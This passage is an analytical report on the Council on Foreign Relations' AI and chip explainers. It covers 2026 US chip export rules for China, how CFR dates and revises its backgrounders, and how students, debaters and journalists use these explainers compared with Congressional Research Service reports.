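McGuire's forecast of the harm from H200 sales is less reliable because it assumes that Nvidia would send China three million of the chips in 2026. He calculates that China could not make that much computing power itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. The rule the Commerce Department published a month later allows far fewer chips.

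### Where the rules stand now

The rule of January 13, 2026 lets companies apply to sell the H200 and similar chips to China, but caps each product's sales there at half its U.S. sales. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, McGuire put the cap at about one million H200s, plus possibly another million of the older H100. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates about 890,000 chips for the H200 and a rival AMD chip combined. Blackwell chips exceed the rule's performance limits.

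Sellers must also certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers and that the Chinese military will not use the chips. McGuire doubts that anyone could honestly make the promise about military use, because likely buyers include Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. He adds that officials could rarely prove such a promise false. He concludes that the United States should deny China all AI chips. This would be stricter than the policy Trump relaxed, which still allowed sales of weaker models.

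American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, nearly all of IAPS's estimate. But the records mark these chips as "Approved, not shipped" and do not confirm any deliveries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In December 2025, McGuire said China's refusal to import certain American chips was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. His view will be harder to defend if these chips remain undelivered because China does not want them.

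The government has meanwhile tightened the rules outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the buyer is. Officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed such sales without a licence.

A broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to export these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt from the requirement for those five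 countries.

The new rule brings back narrower versions of two parts of the AI Diffusion rule, which Trump's administration withdrew: limits on cloud access for Chinese firms and licence requirements for countries that are neither close allies nor under an arms embargo. Horowitz's explainer is therefore useful background again. McGuire wrote that Chinese companies could rent American chips through the cloud. The new rule restricts this, so his comparison needs a correction.

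## How often the pieces are updated and who uses them

CFR revises some of its backgrounders regularly, but there is no sign that it has revised any of its staff explainers on AI or chips since 2024. CFR Education nevertheless gives the AI backgrounder to students as their first reading on the subject. There is good evidence that students use CFR's explainers in general, but much less evidence about who reads the ones on AI and chips.

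### When CFR published the AI and chip explainers

The Council on Foreign Relations shows no date on its AI backgrounder. In a July 2026 copy, the word "Published" appears near the top with nothing after it.

The text gives better clues to when it was written. Berman writes that the world "approaches" a year of record elections, meaning 2024, and that Nvidia's share price more than tripled in 2023. Both remarks fit the last weeks of 2023. Berman also introduces Jessica Brandt as a policy director at the Brookings Institution, another think tank, which suggests the piece was written before Brandt became a fellow at CFR.

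The Council on Foreign Relations' *Americas* topic page supports this date. The page seems to put the newest items first, and it lists the backgrounder just below several pieces whose bylines match articles from the first week of January 2024. CFR may have published an earlier version and revised it that winter. Either way, the text had gone unchanged for about two and a half years by July 2026.

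The chip explainers are easier to date. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2024 listing gives April 29 as the date of "What Is the CHIPS Act?", by Michelle Kurilla. The second In Brief on the law is not among the titled entries for 2024, but it may be one of the untitled ones, which make up 23 of the 80 entries for October alone. One of the In Brief's headings mentions Kamala Harris, which suggests that it was published between late July, when she became a candidate for president, and the November election.

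| Explainer | First published | Last known revision | Latest events covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What Is Artificial Intelligence (AI)?" | By about the end of 2023 | None since then, as of July 2026 | November 2023 |
| "What Is the CHIPS Act?" | April 29, 2024 | None found | April 2024 |
| "The CHIPS Act" | Probably between July and November 2024 | None found | 2024 election campaign |
| "Is 'Made in China 2025' a Threat to Global Trade?" | 2018 | May 13, 2019 | 2019 |

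### What a listed date means

CFR.org has two easily confused kinds of date. The yearly listings appear to give the date of first publication. For example, CFR lists an index of podcast episodes from "2024-2026" under January 6, 2025, so someone must have changed the title later without changing the date.

Other lists appear to give the date of the last revision. The yearly listing gives March 13, 2025 for an explainer on Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland, but the Council on Foreign Relations gives January 22, 2026 elsewhere on its site. The yearly listing also gives February 21, 2025 for a timeline of Ukraine's history, while a reading list from the National Speech and Debate Association (NSDA, 2026) gives February 24, 2026.

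The backgrounders archive dates "Made in China 2025" to May 2019, which is fairly strong evidence that nobody has revised the article since. The date for Kurilla's article comes from a yearly listing and does not rule out a later revision. The article's text is better evidence, since it covers events only up to the preliminary awards of spring 2024.

Readers can't tell from a revision date, even a genuine one, how much of an article changed, because an editor may have rewritten all of it or corrected one number. Searching the text for the most recent year it mentions is a useful check that takes a few seconds and also works when the page has no date.

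Missing dates are a particular problem for students, who often record the day they visited a web page. A student who cites the AI backgrounder with only an access date in 2026 will make its account of American policy look current, although it describes an executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

### How much of the archive is old

Most backgrounders are much older than the one on AI. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations archive listed 1,004 of them by date, 24 to a page. The page with the number 7 in its web address began with "China's Modernizing Military", from February 4, 2020, so more than 800 backgrounders were at least that old.

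If the page numbering starts at 1, the six pages before this one list 144 backgrounders, and the other 860 are dated February 4, 2020, or earlier. If it starts at 0, as it does on many websites, 168 come before this page and 836 are dated February 4, 2020, or earlier. So CFR has left between 83 and 86 percent of its backgrounders unrevised for more than six years.

This overstates the neglect, because many of the old entries were never meant to last. The Council on Foreign Relations still lists "IRAQ: Important Dates in 2005" among its backgrounders, and "MIDDLE EAST: After Arafat" is on one of the last pages of the archive. But even if half the archive consisted of such pieces, about two-thirds of the rest would still be more than six years out of date.

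Some of the neglected pieces cover subjects that have since changed substantially. "The Uncertain Future of the INF Treaty" is from October 2018, and in August 2019 the United States left that treaty, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. "What Brexit Means" is from July 2019, six months before Britain left the European Union. "Made in China 2025" is on the same page of the archive.

CFR presumably revises popular backgrounders more often, so the share of visits that go to old texts is probably well below 83 percent.

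### What CFR revises

The Council on Foreign Relations planned from the beginning to update its backgrounders. When it launched the terrorism encyclopedia that became the backgrounders, it promised "timely answers" and added a weekly summary. At the relaunch, the editors promised regular updates on subjects back in the news.

CFR has kept that promise for some subjects. The Council on Foreign Relations archive from May 2026 includes a page of 24 backgrounders with dates between January and October 2025, and many of the dates fall close to a scheduled event:

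- "What Are Tariffs?" is from April 1, the day before Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.
- "What Is NATO?" is from June 24, the first day of the alliance's summit in The Hague.
- "What Is the U.S. Federal Reserve?" is from September 16, the day before the Fed cut interest rates.
- Four backgrounders on the United Nations are from the five weeks around the opening of its General Assembly in September.

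The backgrounder on ties between China and Russia is from September 18, about two weeks after their leaders appeared together at a military parade in Beijing.

AI policy has fewer scheduled events than the United Nations, but it has been in the news constantly since 2023. By its own standard, CFR should have revised the AI backgrounder several times by now.

CFR kept publishing during the gap, so a general lack of output does not explain it. Its yearly listings contain 846 articles for 2024, 1,004 for 2025 and 587 for 2026 up to late July. Staff writers also published new explainers on topics including the US Agency for International Development, critical minerals and visas for skilled workers. A change of staff may be part of the reason for the gap. The last titled piece with Berman's byline in the 2024 and 2025 listings is from September 2024, so another writer would probably have to take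 over the AI backgrounder.

CFR has mostly responded to AI news with new articles by its fellows, often within a day. Michael Horowitz's piece on Trump's first AI executive order is dated January 24, 2025, the day after Trump signed it. Seven fellows assessed the administration's AI Action Plan on July 24, the day after it came out. Three responded to the H200 decision the day after Trump announced it, and Chris McGuire's criticism of the new chip export rule is dated January 14, 2026, the day after the rule came out.

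These pieces come out promptly, and their dates make them easier to use safely than an undated backgrounder. But each covers a single decision, so a newcomer updating Berman's account of American policy would have to do the work a backgrounder is meant to do: read several pieces in order, work out which measures were still in force, and separate the facts from the fellows' recommendations.

### Students and debaters

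The clearest evidence of educational use comes from CFR itself. CFR Education's *What Is AI?* refers students to Berman's backgrounder and is the first of five parts in the collection "How Is AI Changing the World?" The next three parts are readings on how governments use AI, AI in war, and AI and climate change, and the last is a simulation on AI regulation. The reading on governments covers both population control in Xinjiang and uses that support democracy.

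CFR Education recommends only the backgrounder's introduction and its sections on how people define AI and how it developed. This is a sensible choice because definitions and history go out of date more slowly than law. The selection also leaves out the faulty figures on jobs and computing power, although the history section includes Berman's inflated figure for CHIPS Act spending on semiconductors.

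Students also begin the collection with a text from 2023, when Biden was president, and finish with a briefing from Trump's second term, with no warning of the change in period. A teacher can solve most of this problem by telling the class when Berman wrote the backgrounder.

The collection shows that CFR considers the backgrounder suitable for classrooms, but not how many teachers assign it or how much of it their students read.

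High school debaters are another audience. The National Speech & Debate Association's 2026 list gives CFR readings for extemporaneous speaking, a contest in which students draw a question about current affairs and have about half an hour to prepare a speech. Short explainers suit them because they need sources they can absorb quickly. Besides backgrounders, the readings include a monthly summary of China's activities in the Indo-Pacific and a CFR Education reading on Asian politics.

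This is good evidence that CFR's explainers reach debaters, but these readings are not about AI or chips. The AI backgrounder would also be an awkward source in this contest, because speakers usually say a source's date aloud and judges may mark down old evidence. A debater facing a question about chip exports would do better to use one of the fellows' pieces.

The same caution applies to library guides and university syllabuses. A librarian who links to CFR's home page or its list of backgrounders is recommending the publisher, and may never have opened the article on AI. A syllabus that assigns a particular explainer is stronger evidence, because the lecturer has presumably read it and decided it fits the course. But lecturers often reuse old reading lists, so the choice may date from when the article was new.

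### Journalists and other writers

CFR's fellows are probably more useful to journalists than its staff-written explainers, because a reporter covering a new chip rule needs an expert to quote and the explainers offer only background. CFR held a press briefing on chip controls in December 2025, the month of the H200 decision. The briefing shows that CFR wants to influence coverage of chip controls, but not that reporters read its In Briefs on the CHIPS Act.

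News articles and Wikipedia entries that cite an explainer by name are more direct evidence of use, because they show that at least one writer relied on it for a particular fact. They are weak evidence that the fact is still correct, because writers rarely return to old citations. If someone cited the early In Brief in 2024 for its claim about higher-end chips, the citation is probably still there.

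CFR does not appear to publish readership figures for individual explainers, including those on AI and chips. Backgrounders were its most popular online content in 2018, but that was about five years before the one on AI, and the popularity of a thousand articles as a group is weak evidence about any one of them.

### The alternative from Congress's researchers

Congressional Research Service reports are the obvious alternative for American policy. They are also free, and they avoid recommending policies because the service works for members of both parties. Each report is dated on its cover, and Congress's website keeps earlier versions of many reports, so readers can see when the text changed.

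Kurilla's In Brief covers only the preliminary CHIPS Act awards, while the service's 2026 report includes the final ones and covers what has happened to the companies' projects since. The report is the better source for anyone writing about the subsidies today.

The reports are usually much longer than CFR's explainers and concentrate on what Congress has done or might do, which can be tedious for someone who only wants to know why chips matter. They also go out of date. The service's 2023 answers to common questions about the CHIPS Act came out before any of the large awards. But readers can see the year on the cover and know to look for something newer.

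An old CFR explainer may still be a better place to start than the longer report. Kurilla's brief explanation of the purpose of the CHIPS Act makes the report much easier to follow. The AI backgrounder can likewise introduce the debates about jobs, extinction and open-source models, where the main positions have changed less than the law. Readers who stop there are most at risk of relying on outdated information, especially since the page does not show how old it is.
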